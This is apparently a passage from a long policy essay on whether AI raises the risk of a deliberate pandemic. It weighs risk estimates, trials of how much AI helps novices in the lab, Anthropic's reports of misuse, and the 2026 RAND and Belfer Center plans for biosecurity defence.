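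*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* focuses on lone attackers and combines past cases with expert estimates. In its model, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gives substantially more science graduates the necessary skills and helps them plan. This increase of 0.85 percentage points adds an average of 12,000 deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

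*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a newer survey, from early 2026, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The event they forecast was slightly broader, since an outbreak also counted if it caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned that AI had given beginners no significant help in a laboratory trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

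That is much lower than the 1.5% the earlier panel had expected once AI passed the virology test, even though AI had passed it before the second survey began. The two surveys had different participants, who may have disagreed about what the test meant. The earlier experts may also have overestimated how much their views would change, or the trial may have given the later group better evidence about practical skills. But the trial used AI models from mid-2025, and the forecasters expected later models to help more. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

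The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the first round of the 2026 survey, a quarter of respondents gave estimates of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

| Estimate | Event | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Deliberate pandemic that threatens civilisation, if a suitable agent is publicly known | 1.4% to 22.2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Global pandemic from a research accident or misuse | 0.016% to 0.8% |
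| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI capabilities |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15%, or 1.0% with AI assistance |
| Parry and colleagues, 2026 | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% |

Only two of these five estimates, the one by Gopal and colleagues and the one from the lone-attacker model, cover only deliberate attacks. The two surveys also include laboratory accidents, so a respondent who believes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory would count it as a past example and might reasonably give a higher figure.

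### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad thinks the high estimates of existential risk lack a supporting argument. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he searches Ord's chapter on pandemics for an argument that would justify a risk of one in 30. He finds facts that sceptics also accept, but no reasoning that leads from those facts to the number.

Ord, for instance, describes pathogens escaping from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for agents that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a pandemic on that scale would have a one-in-30 chance of ending civilisation for good. In its report on this research, Gryphon modelled at most 80 million deaths. Ord describes the size of the Soviet programme but does not mention that it struggled to produce weapons of much military use. He suggests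 in one sentence that states might develop an extinction-level disease as a deterrent, and Thorstad points out that nuclear weapons are already a more targeted deterrent.

Ord says that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, and asks what will happen when groups like it can create a pandemic. Thorstad replies that the claim about Aum is false and that "questions are not arguments". The historical evidence largely supports Thorstad about Aum, since Asahara expected his followers to survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make Ord's mistake in saying that the group sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Even if Aum had wanted everyone dead, that would show only that the motive exists, not that technology will soon make it possible to kill everyone.

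Thorstad is right that Ord does not derive his estimate of one in 30, so it is not a measurement. But the weakness of Ord's argument is not evidence that the probability is low. Thorstad gives separate reasons for doubt, including the resilience of past societies and the difficulty of creating such a pathogen, but these do not produce a precise estimate either.

He also argues that Ord needs especially strong evidence because most experts are deeply sceptical. His evidence for that scepticism is fairly thin. The essay cites a study of "myths" about synthetic biology, a paper on amateur biologists and a specialist's view of the Soviet programme. None of these is a survey of a representative group of experts on the probability of an existential catastrophe. According to the study of myths, a typical bioterrorist attack would be crude and limited, which is compatible with a small chance of something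 far worse. The tournament's biological experts estimated the risk at about one third of Ord's figure, but they were few and probably unusually worried. It is therefore unclear what most biosecurity experts believe.

In the comments on Thorstad's essay, one reader argued that evidence about amateur biology today is a poor guide to what amateurs might be able to do in 2085. Another agreed that the risk would probably rise but replied that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, and still found Ord's estimate "ad hoc and opaque". Both points are fair, but neither helps much in choosing a number.

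### When a small probability justifies action

Millett and Snyder-Beattie put a price on their argument that even a tiny risk of extinction is worth reducing. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to strengthen health systems worldwide. They assumed that this would reduce existential risk by only 1%, and that extinction would cost about 10¹⁶ future years of life. At the top of the range in their laboratory-research model, the annual risk of 0.00008% adds up to 0.008%, or 0.00008, over a century, and the cost per year of life saved is

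$250 billion / (0.00008 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) ≈ $31

At the bottom of the range, the cost is about $1,600 per year of life, still far below the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable for a year of healthy life.

The result depends on how much weight we give to people who do not yet exist. If future benefits lose 5% of their value each year, the cost rises to between $330,000 and $16 million, and ordinary healthcare becomes a better use of the money. With the same discount but the higher risks from the Oxford survey, the cost is $1,300 to $52,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that the near-term benefits alone justify the spending if the existential risk is above about one in 10,000 a year. Ord's figure and the tournament experts' median are above that threshold, while the superforecasters' median and all three calculated estimates are well below it.

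The harm from smaller epidemics can justify spending on prevention without counting the benefits to distant generations. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year and values the harm at about $100 billion a year. If that is roughly right, preventing a tenth of the harm would be worth about $10 billion a year, even if no disease could cause human extinction.

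## AI assistance and how many people could attempt a release

Even if each person is very unlikely to release a pandemic, the total risk can be large if enough people have the means to do so. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, makes this argument in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023). He concedes that no biological attack by an individual or small group is known to have killed more than five people, but he thinks this record is a poor guide because he fears a different kind of attacker.

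### Rare people and falling barriers

Kaufman expects that starting a catastrophic pandemic will take less and less knowledge, talent and money, with or without AI. As it gets easier, different people become a concern. Unlike terrorists, who use fear as a political tool, someone who thinks the planet would be better off without humans, or who cares above all about ending suffering, has no use for a small attack. It would cause misery without achieving their goal. Such a person has no reason to act while extinction is out of reach, and so doesn't appear in terrorism statistics.

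If N people are able to attempt a release, and a share w of them want everyone dead enough to try, then

expected attackers = N × w

As an invented example, suppose that w, the share of able people who would attack, is one in a million. With 10,000 able people, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance of at least one. With 10 million able people, the expected number is 10, and at least one is almost certain. The number of attackers can rise this way without anyone becoming more hostile to humanity. Toby Ord made the same point in an interview that Thorstad quotes, saying that the pool that might include an omnicidal person could grow "thousands or millions of times larger".

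Ten attackers would not mean ten pandemics, because each would still have to avoid the police and succeed.

### Are skill and motive independent?

The calculation assumes that people who gain the ability are just as likely to want a catastrophe as people who already have it. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People who can handle dangerous pathogens today have usually spent years in training, and have colleagues, salaries and reputations to lose. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will give similar abilities to people who are malicious but otherwise average, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Kaufman suspects that the wish for human extinction is unusually common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom could work in secret for years.

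The table shows how much this matters if the number of able people grows from 10,000 to 10 million.

| Assumption | Willing among the first 10,000 | Willing among the newcomers | Expected attackers before | Expected attackers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and motive are independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 10 |
| Skilled people are less willing | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 10 |
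| Skilled people are more willing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If Amodei is right, the good behaviour of today's experts is weak evidence of what newcomers would do. If Kaufman is right about engineering-minded people, more of the danger already exists, so wider access adds less, though an elevenfold increase would still be serious.

The record of past attacks can't establish how rare the wish to exterminate humanity is. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. At 10,000 a year, 25 years would produce 250,000 graduates. If one in a million wanted to exterminate humanity, the expected number among them would be 0.25, so there would most likely be none. Even if we knew that none of the 250,000 had the wish, a standard 95% upper limit on its frequency would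 be about one in 83,000, or 12 times the share in the first row.

The longer it takes to acquire the skills, the more time the motive has to fade. Someone who wants everyone dead could enrol in a biology degree, but might feel differently before finishing it. Suppose that the wish lasts one year on average, with the same chance of fading at every moment, and that preparation takes five years. About 0.7% of the people who began would still want to go through with it. If preparation took three months, 78% would. Faster learning could therefore add more risk than a count of able people suggests, particularly from people acting out of despair, whose wish may not last.

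### The step from "easier" to "likely"

Warnings of this kind are older than AI. In *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017), the philosopher Søren Holm argues that bioethicists have recycled the same argument for one technology after another since at least the 1970s. He reconstructs it roughly as follows:

- P1: Some people are bent on mass destruction.
- P2: Disease is one way to achieve it.
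- P3: A new technology makes it easier for bioterrorists to produce a dangerous pathogen.
- P4: The technology makes it cheaper.
- P5: The technology makes the work easier to hide.
- C1: Therefore bioterrorists are likely to use the technology.
- P6: A major attack would be very bad.
- C2: Therefore bioethicists ought to take the risk very seriously.

Holm accepts P1, P2 and P6. He doubts P3 to P5, and he doubts that they would support C1 even if they were true. Showing that a technology makes an attack easier than before does not show that an attack is likely. If the yearly chance of an attack started at one in a billion, it could rise a thousandfold and still be only one in a million. Kaufman's calculation shows that estimating the likelihood would require the number of able people and the share who are willing. Nobody has measured either, so the calculation does not establish C1.

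Holm also thinks the argument neglects how governments would respond to a smaller attack. He counts an attack as catastrophic if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today. An attack that killed one million would fall far short of that, but it would bring so much regulation and surveillance that P3 to P5 would no longer be true. The catastrophe would therefore have to come before any other major attack, which he considers possible but not very likely.

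Kaufman's essay contains a reply, because the people he fears would skip the smaller attacks that might serve as a warning. Yet they would not be the only ones to gain the ability. Suppose that for every would-be exterminator, k other people would use disease for a limited purpose, and that chance decides who acts first. The exterminator then goes first with probability

1 / (k + 1)

This is 10% if k is nine, and 50% if k is one. The earlier cases suggest that k may be fairly low, since people with limited aims have mostly chosen other weapons. If the first attacker used a contagious disease, the attack that served as the warning might itself cause a pandemic.

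A commenter on Kaufman's essay objected instead that Kaufman was worrying about the wrong people. The commenter argued that some capable organisations would risk the collapse of civilisation to get what they want, though they would never seek extinction, and that they probably have far more resources than anyone who does seek it. If ten lone exterminators each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a civilisation-scale pandemic, the expected number of such pandemics would be 0.001. If five governments or large groups each had a one-in-100 chance of causing one through a gamble that went wrong, the expected number would be 0.05, or 50 times as many. Lone exterminators might still pose the greater risk of extinction, because RAND's team thought an actor would have to intend extinction to cause it.

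If the commenter is right, the number of individuals able to attempt a release accounts for only a small part of the danger of civilisational collapse. That number would matter much more if one person could do what now takes an institution, which depends on how much AI helps.

### Trials of AI assistance

Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available sources give. Researchers usually measure it by giving some people AI and the internet and others only the internet, then comparing their results.

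In an early experiment, reported in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND had teams of experts play malicious non-state actors and plan a hypothetical attack, some of them with a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the finding as conclusive. With only 15 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

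AI has since begun to help novices a great deal with written and computer-based problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on one test of virology knowledge from 5% to 28%.

Results for laboratory work have been different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on a series of tasks for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose who could use the leading AI models, which ran without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed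 the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and at nearly every intermediate step, more of its members got that far. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish.

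Even the top of that range is far below the thousandfold increase in the number of capable people that makes Kaufman's calculation alarming. The comparison is loose, because succeeding at a task in a fully equipped laboratory does not show that someone could carry out an attack. But if AI had already turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, the trial would very probably have detected it.

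One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the result should lower estimates of the current risk somewhat. His reasons for caution are that companies released four leading models during the trial, 40% of the AI group never used the models' ability to interpret images, and the trial tested only beginners. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory, also found hints of a benefit but no significant difference.

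If beginners in the 2025 trial failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better advice may not help such people much. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. 2026 models give more accurate advice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at the same nonprofit, SecureBio, warn against relying on inexperience for security. Ouagrham-Gormley's work on secret programmes still gives reason to think practical skill matters, but the trial supports her view less than it first appeared to. Only a new trial with current models could show how much people in the lab benefit from better advice.

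### Tests of the newest models

Skilled people may gain more from AI than beginners. In Anthropic's 2026 test of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise when using AI and 0.37 when using only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Most of the experts interviewed by the publication Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors using AI than about novices. The 2001 anthrax letters are a possible precedent for an attack by a skilled person, since the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense scientist sent them.

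OpenAI's newest published tests measure what a model can do by itself. Turner (2026) describes three of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. Another tested whether it could invent new computational methods in biology. In the third, Sequitur Research, an outside group, measured how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out on its own, in simulation and with harmless organisms.

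These tests bear on Kaufman's argument because someone who could have a machine do the work would not need to learn how to do it. But a simulation can't show whether the work would succeed with real equipment, and a model that predicts experiments well is at least as useful for developing medicines. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. No test of a model can show how many people want a pandemic or would escape the police.

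### Anthropic's five cases

Evidence about real users is much scarcer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for biological research that might also support weapons development. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own platform. Three of the cases mainly involved viruses, and two mainly involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

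The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and several had links to state institutions. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, banned the accounts it identified, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

The evidence about the users' intent is ambiguous. They concealed their locations, but anyone in those countries would have to do that to use Claude, whatever their purpose. One project was meant for a military research institute, though armies also fund vaccines. In the most suspicious case, a researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and proteins vaguely in progress reports, which could indicate a weapons programme or ordinary secrecy in state-funded science.

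Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said nobody had announced a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way" (Engadget, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*). Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said companies like Anthropic are having to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

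Even a scientist's honest answer might not reveal what the work is for, because scientists may not know that their government's purpose is hostile. Anthropic compares the cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation with a civilian cover, where most of the researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A company that sees only the conversations has little chance of detecting such a purpose.

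The five cases were also selected as the most notable. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance, and none of the five cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers' determination to use American AI for work with possible military uses, and "not of the imminence of biological threats".

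These cases don't support Kaufman's prediction about omnicidal individuals, because the users weren't beginners and, as far as anyone can tell, didn't want humanity to end. The cases fit better with the objection that capable institutions matter more, since scientists at such institutions are already using AI. But they don't count against Kaufman's prediction either, because a lone attacker might use another company's model or reveal nothing in conversation.

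### Whether AI scenarios crowd out real weapons

A month before the disclosure, two specialists in weapons policy, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), argued in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that current debates about unconventional weapons had lost touch with evidence and were "so fantastical as to be unserious". They write that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. They grant that the concerns about AI may be valid, but think officials who plan around imagined futures will be unprepared for the attacks that actually come.

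Arnold and Mauroni see a precedent in the years after September 2001, when, they say, speculative scenarios from people outside the field drowned out specialists in both terrorism and weapons. The government has since lost much of the expertise that might correct such scenarios. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a University of Maryland database of attacks and plots by non-state groups lost its federal funding in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to test the assumptions behind each scenario, and suggest that AI companies pay for the database if they are serious about reducing risk.

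Their warning about evidence is stronger than their claim about crowding out. Congress and the Pentagon made the first two cuts before chatbots were widely available, so fear of AI weapons cannot have caused them. Officials can also prepare for both dangers at once, since hospitals and investigators would need many of the same abilities whether or not an attacker had used AI. But ministers' attention is limited, and considering a hypothetical superweapon leaves them less time for North Korea.

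The usual answer to a demand for real-world evidence is that nobody should wait for an attack to provide it. If the true chance of a deliberate pandemic were 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

so two quiet decades would be only weak evidence that the risk was lower. Kaufman's omnicidal attackers would make the record even less informative, because they would not attempt anything small first. The trial's researcher at METR makes a related point about timing. Safeguards on AI models can take months to build, so companies should develop them before a trial shows an urgent need.

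The same reasoning could justify preparing for any disaster that has never happened, but in the AI case researchers can gather evidence without waiting for an attack. They can repeat the laboratory trial with current models, run one with experts, and check whether the results change. If several such trials found little uplift, the case for Arnold and Mauroni's priorities would be stronger. A large effect among beginners would support Kaufman's premise that many more people are becoming able to attempt a release, but the share willing to do so would remain as uncertain as before.

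Kaelber (2026), a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks extreme predictions lead people to propose unrealistic and destabilising remedies, while biologists who dismiss the danger encourage complacency. He expects the near-term threat to resemble the threats from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes. The main defence would then be the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, which would be worth having even if nobody ever used AI to attack.

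## Two 2026 plans for deterring a release

Kaelber considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the main defence. It is one part of two broader plans that American specialists published in August 2026. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* concentrates on stopping attackers before they release anything. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, also covers the aftermath and treats a country's ability to recover as a deterrent.

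### RAND's nine defences

The RAND team considered only attacks at least about ten times as large as COVID-19, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). In excess deaths, that would be about 221 million people, or 2.8% of humanity. Johnson and Mueller's main estimate for the 1918 influenza is almost the same percentage, so an attack could meet the threshold without ending civilisation. A threshold well below extinction makes sense for a prevention plan, because nobody who stops an attempt can know how far the disease would have spread.

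The team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. The team thinks AI might lower the motivational barriers to biological weapons as well as the technical and operational ones, which would make Kaufman's problem worse. If ten times as many people could attempt a release, and better odds of success made each of them twice as likely to try, the expected number of attackers would rise twentyfold.

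RAND proposes nine defences in four classes. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they aim to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse early and deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

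The hardest defences would take more than four years to build, and AI may advance a lot in that time. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has recently doubled about every 4.3 months. Four more years at that rate would bring about 11 doublings, making the tasks about 2,000 times as long. The estimate is based mostly on software work, not biology, and the trend may not last. But even at a much slower rate, the people building these defences would be preparing for models that nobody has seen yet.

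The team also sees value in pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since each may see only a fragment that means nothing by itself. If three organisations each suspected one innocent customer in 100, and their suspicions were unrelated, all three would suspect only one innocent customer in a million. Real suspicions would overlap much more, because a scientist with good reasons to study a dangerous virus may look odd to everybody. Pooling would also require companies to share information about customers who had done nothing wrong.

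### Attackers who are easier to block or to deter

The most useful part of RAND's plan is a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. A lone person with little training depends on others for information and materials, so withholding these may be enough to prevent an attack. A state has its own scientists and laboratories, so outsiders mostly can't block it, but threats can influence it because it has territory, trade and a population to lose. ScholarPeer cites ideologically driven groups as attackers who are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

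For any one attacker, the two approaches combine as

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt gets through

Deterrence lowers the first term and blocking lowers the second, so for each attacker, a government should work on whichever term it can reduce more easily.

The earlier cases mostly fit this pattern. Threats did little to restrain Aum, but more vigilant police might have stopped it. No outsider could have closed the Soviet laboratories, yet as far as anyone knows the Soviet Union never used its contagious weapons abroad. Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, is an exception. Controls aimed at outsiders would not have blocked him, but he seems to have feared being caught. The most dangerous exception would be a ruler who has a state's laboratories and expects to lose everything anyway, because neither approach works well against such a person.

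### Layers that fail together

RAND's defences overlap so that one can catch an attacker who gets past another. If three layers each stop half of all attempts, and do so independently, the share that gets through is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/8

If the three layers always fail together, half of all attempts get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Layers can fail together simply because attackers differ in skill. Imagine that half of all attempts come from novices, whom each layer stops 90% of the time, and half from experts, whom each layer stops only 10% of the time. Each layer still stops half of all attempts, as before, but the share that gets past all three is now

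0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 36.5%

That is almost three times as many as one in eight, and experts make nearly all the successful attempts. More layers of the same kind would do little to stop them, which supports RAND's conclusion that governments need to deter the most capable attackers.

Layers may also depend on the same institutions, so a plan with nine defences may have far fewer than nine independent ones. Early warning, developing treatments and searching for a culprit all need public laboratories that can test samples quickly. A government that dismisses their staff weakens all three.

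### The Belfer Center's case for resilience

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider the two traditional forms of deterrence, punishment and denial, insufficient against disease. Punishment depends on identifying the attacker, and some governments are willing to take the risk. Denial, in their usage, includes keeping dangerous capabilities out of an adversary's hands. They doubt this can work in biology, because the same tools and skills also produce medicines and economic growth. They also think the attacker has a natural advantage, because a pathogen multiplies by itself while defenders must spend heavily and usually react late.

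Their alternative is to reduce what an attacker could expect to gain even from a successful release, starting with detection. They want a nationwide monitoring system, with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how fast it must find an outbreak. Laboratories would monitor sewage and sequence the genetic material in samples without looking for a particular disease. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 20 days earlier faces an outbreak one sixteenth the size. A trust fund would pay for the system over several years and release emergency money automatically.

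For countermeasures, the plan proposes a reserve of laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines commit aircraft to the military in case it needs them. Major hospitals would have contracts in place to start clinical trials at once, and researchers would prepare prototype vaccines for the families of viruses that pose the greatest risk. The plan also calls for supplying tests and protective equipment quickly. Good masks are especially valuable early on because they can protect people before there is a vaccine.

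For recovery, the plan relies on emergency teams, regular exercises and a larger domestic drug industry that would depend less on Chinese ingredients. It also proposes a national institute that would combine AI with biological data to speed up the search for treatments.

The difference between denial and resilience is partly a matter of words. Guerra (2026), RAND's lead author, uses "deterrence by denial" in *Newly created viruses are a warning* to mean dissuading attackers by showing that a rapid response would keep the damage low. An earlier War on the Rocks article used the term in much the same way, for preventing biological weapons from having the effect their users intend. Whether a vaccine counts as denial or resilience depends on what the attacker wanted. It makes an attack meant to cause mass death fail, but if the attacker only wanted to start an epidemic, the attack has already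 succeeded and the vaccine limits the damage.

### A state, a political group and an omnicidal attacker

Resilience ought to work best against a government that wants a military advantage. If its enemy's hospitals and factories could recover within weeks, a release would gain the government little and still expose it to blowback and disgrace. Resilience would also make a doomsday disease less tempting as a deterrent. If better medicine cut the threatened loss in the earlier example from 10,000 to 1,000, the aggressor would have to believe there was more than a 10% chance that the victim would carry out the threat, up from 1%, for the threat to work.

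Resilience would have done much less to deter a release in Zilinskas's scenario, where the attack came after a nuclear exchange had left the enemy's laboratories and factories in ruins.

Resilience could also remove a restraint on the country that has it, because good vaccines and early warning reduce the blowback its government can expect from a release. If one government could protect its population much faster than its enemies could protect theirs, it would have less reason to fear a contagious weapon. Near-universal smallpox vaccination may have had this effect on Soviet planners. Sharing warnings and vaccines widely would reduce the advantage, so resilience is a safer strategy when many countries have it.

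The case for resilience is weaker with a political group such as al-Qaeda. Such groups already prefer other weapons, and one that wants a spectacular attack would find a quickly contained outbreak even less attractive. But it may not need many deaths to succeed. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and still closed a Washington mail centre for more than two years. To prevent that kind of success, a government would have to reopen buildings quickly and persuade people that they were safe, as well as treat the sick. Even then the group might turn to bombs, much as Aum turned to sarin when its biological weapons failed.

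In theory, people who want human extinction should be the easiest to deter. One well-protected country would be enough to prevent extinction, and by Kaufman's reasoning, they have no reason to act while extinction is unachievable. Good defences might therefore keep them waiting indefinitely. This assumes that they judge their chances correctly, which the founders of R.I.S.E. plainly did not. Other attackers may want to kill as many people as they can when they die, without needing to kill everyone, and resilience gives them less reason to hold back than it gives those who want extinction. For lone attackers of either kind, RAND's emphasis on blocking seems right.

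### Whether attackers would notice

Guerra writes that a country's ability to respond deters attackers only if the country demonstrates it publicly. She suggests the best way to do this is to respond fast to natural outbreaks anywhere in the world. Her example is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund that recently paid for fast-track work on a vaccine for an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A foreign intelligence service would probably study such a response closely, but a lone attacker might know only what was in the news and might not believe it.

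Demonstrations can also encourage attackers. Several analysts warned after the early failures of the American response to COVID-19 that hostile powers might take a new interest in biological weapons, according to War on the Rocks. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that the fastest vaccine in history was developed during the same pandemic. An attacker could find some evidence that American science is formidable and some that American society is fragile, and could draw either conclusion.

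It is hard to test whether resilience deters anyone, because attacks are rare. If better defences cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5% a year, the chance of seeing no attack in 20 years would rise only from 82% to 90%.

The stronger argument for resilience is that it limits the damage from every outbreak, including natural ones. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite the International Monetary Fund's estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If a pandemic that costly happened once every 50 years on average, preventing a tenth of the loss would be worth

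0.1 × $13.8 trillion / 50 ≈ $28 billion a year

even if no attacker ever heard of the preparations. The deterrent effect would be a welcome addition, but a government that counted on it might neglect defences that work against people who can't be deterred.

### What exists in December 2026

Many companies that make DNA to order already screen orders voluntarily. Under the legal requirement Guerra describes for the United States, suppliers would have to verify that each customer is a legitimate researcher, keep a record of every order so that investigators could trace it, and compare orders with a list of sequences known to be dangerous. She thinks the same rules should cover sales of machines that make DNA. The heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, but in September Guerra still described the federal legislation as proposed. Both 2026 plans treat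 screening as one layer among several.

AI companies have introduced safeguards of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between technical safeguards, which prevent people from getting harmful help from a model, and "societal" safeguards outside the model, such as supply-chain controls. War on the Rocks reported that in 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under its strictest protections because the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice build a far more destructive weapon. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would reach a "high" level of capability in biology. Axios reported that by August 2026 Anthropic was withholding its most capable model's protein design and other biological research abilities from general users.

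These are largely decisions that each company makes for itself. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Officials can agree on a trigger while nobody is under pressure. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the disputed laboratory trials show how hard it is to tell when AI has become dangerous. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require companies to test advanced models before release, monitor them for misuse afterwards and report incidents. They would reward compliance with tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from lawsuits.

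Disease monitoring is further along in some countries than in others. The UK Health Security Agency leads mSCAPE, a programme that analyses genetic material in samples to detect and track emerging pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that the programme was not specifically designed to find AI-made viruses but could still be relevant to them. The United States has many separate monitoring efforts, and the Belfer plan is largely an attempt to turn them into a national system with lasting funding.

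The US Army has had a biological defence strategy since 2021, which aims to keep its forces able to operate through an outbreak or an attack. This is deterrence by denial on a small scale, because an enemy gains little by infecting an army that can keep fighting. On 12 March 2026, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and National Defense University presented a broader "Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence" to more than 100 senior leaders, according to Tune. DiEuliis and Giordano wrote about the framework later that month, calling denial a cornerstone of strategic defence but insufficient by itself.

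Participants at the Livermore workshop reached a similar view, according to the laboratory's centre for security research (CGSR, 2026). They wanted different strategies for different attackers and types of attack, and thought governments would have to accept some biological risks because they could not eliminate them all. They also saw renewed interest at the Pentagon in fitting deterrence to biological threats, after little evident concern two years earlier.

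Other parts of the American government, however, have weakened early warning at home and abroad by cutting state and local public health and withdrawing from the World Health Organization. In August 2025 the health department also began to wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. The department said it would move the money to other vaccine technologies that it considered safer and more broadly effective. But the Belfer plan depends on repeating the record speed of the COVID-19 vaccines, which relied on mRNA. These cuts could weaken several layers at once, in which case three layers would perform little better than one.

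Specialists largely agree about what to build. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for investment in surveillance, medical countermeasures, forensics, AI safeguards and DNA screening. The Belfer plan, published a month later, includes all of these. Finding the money and passing the laws seem to be bigger obstacles than designing the defences.

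### The price for research

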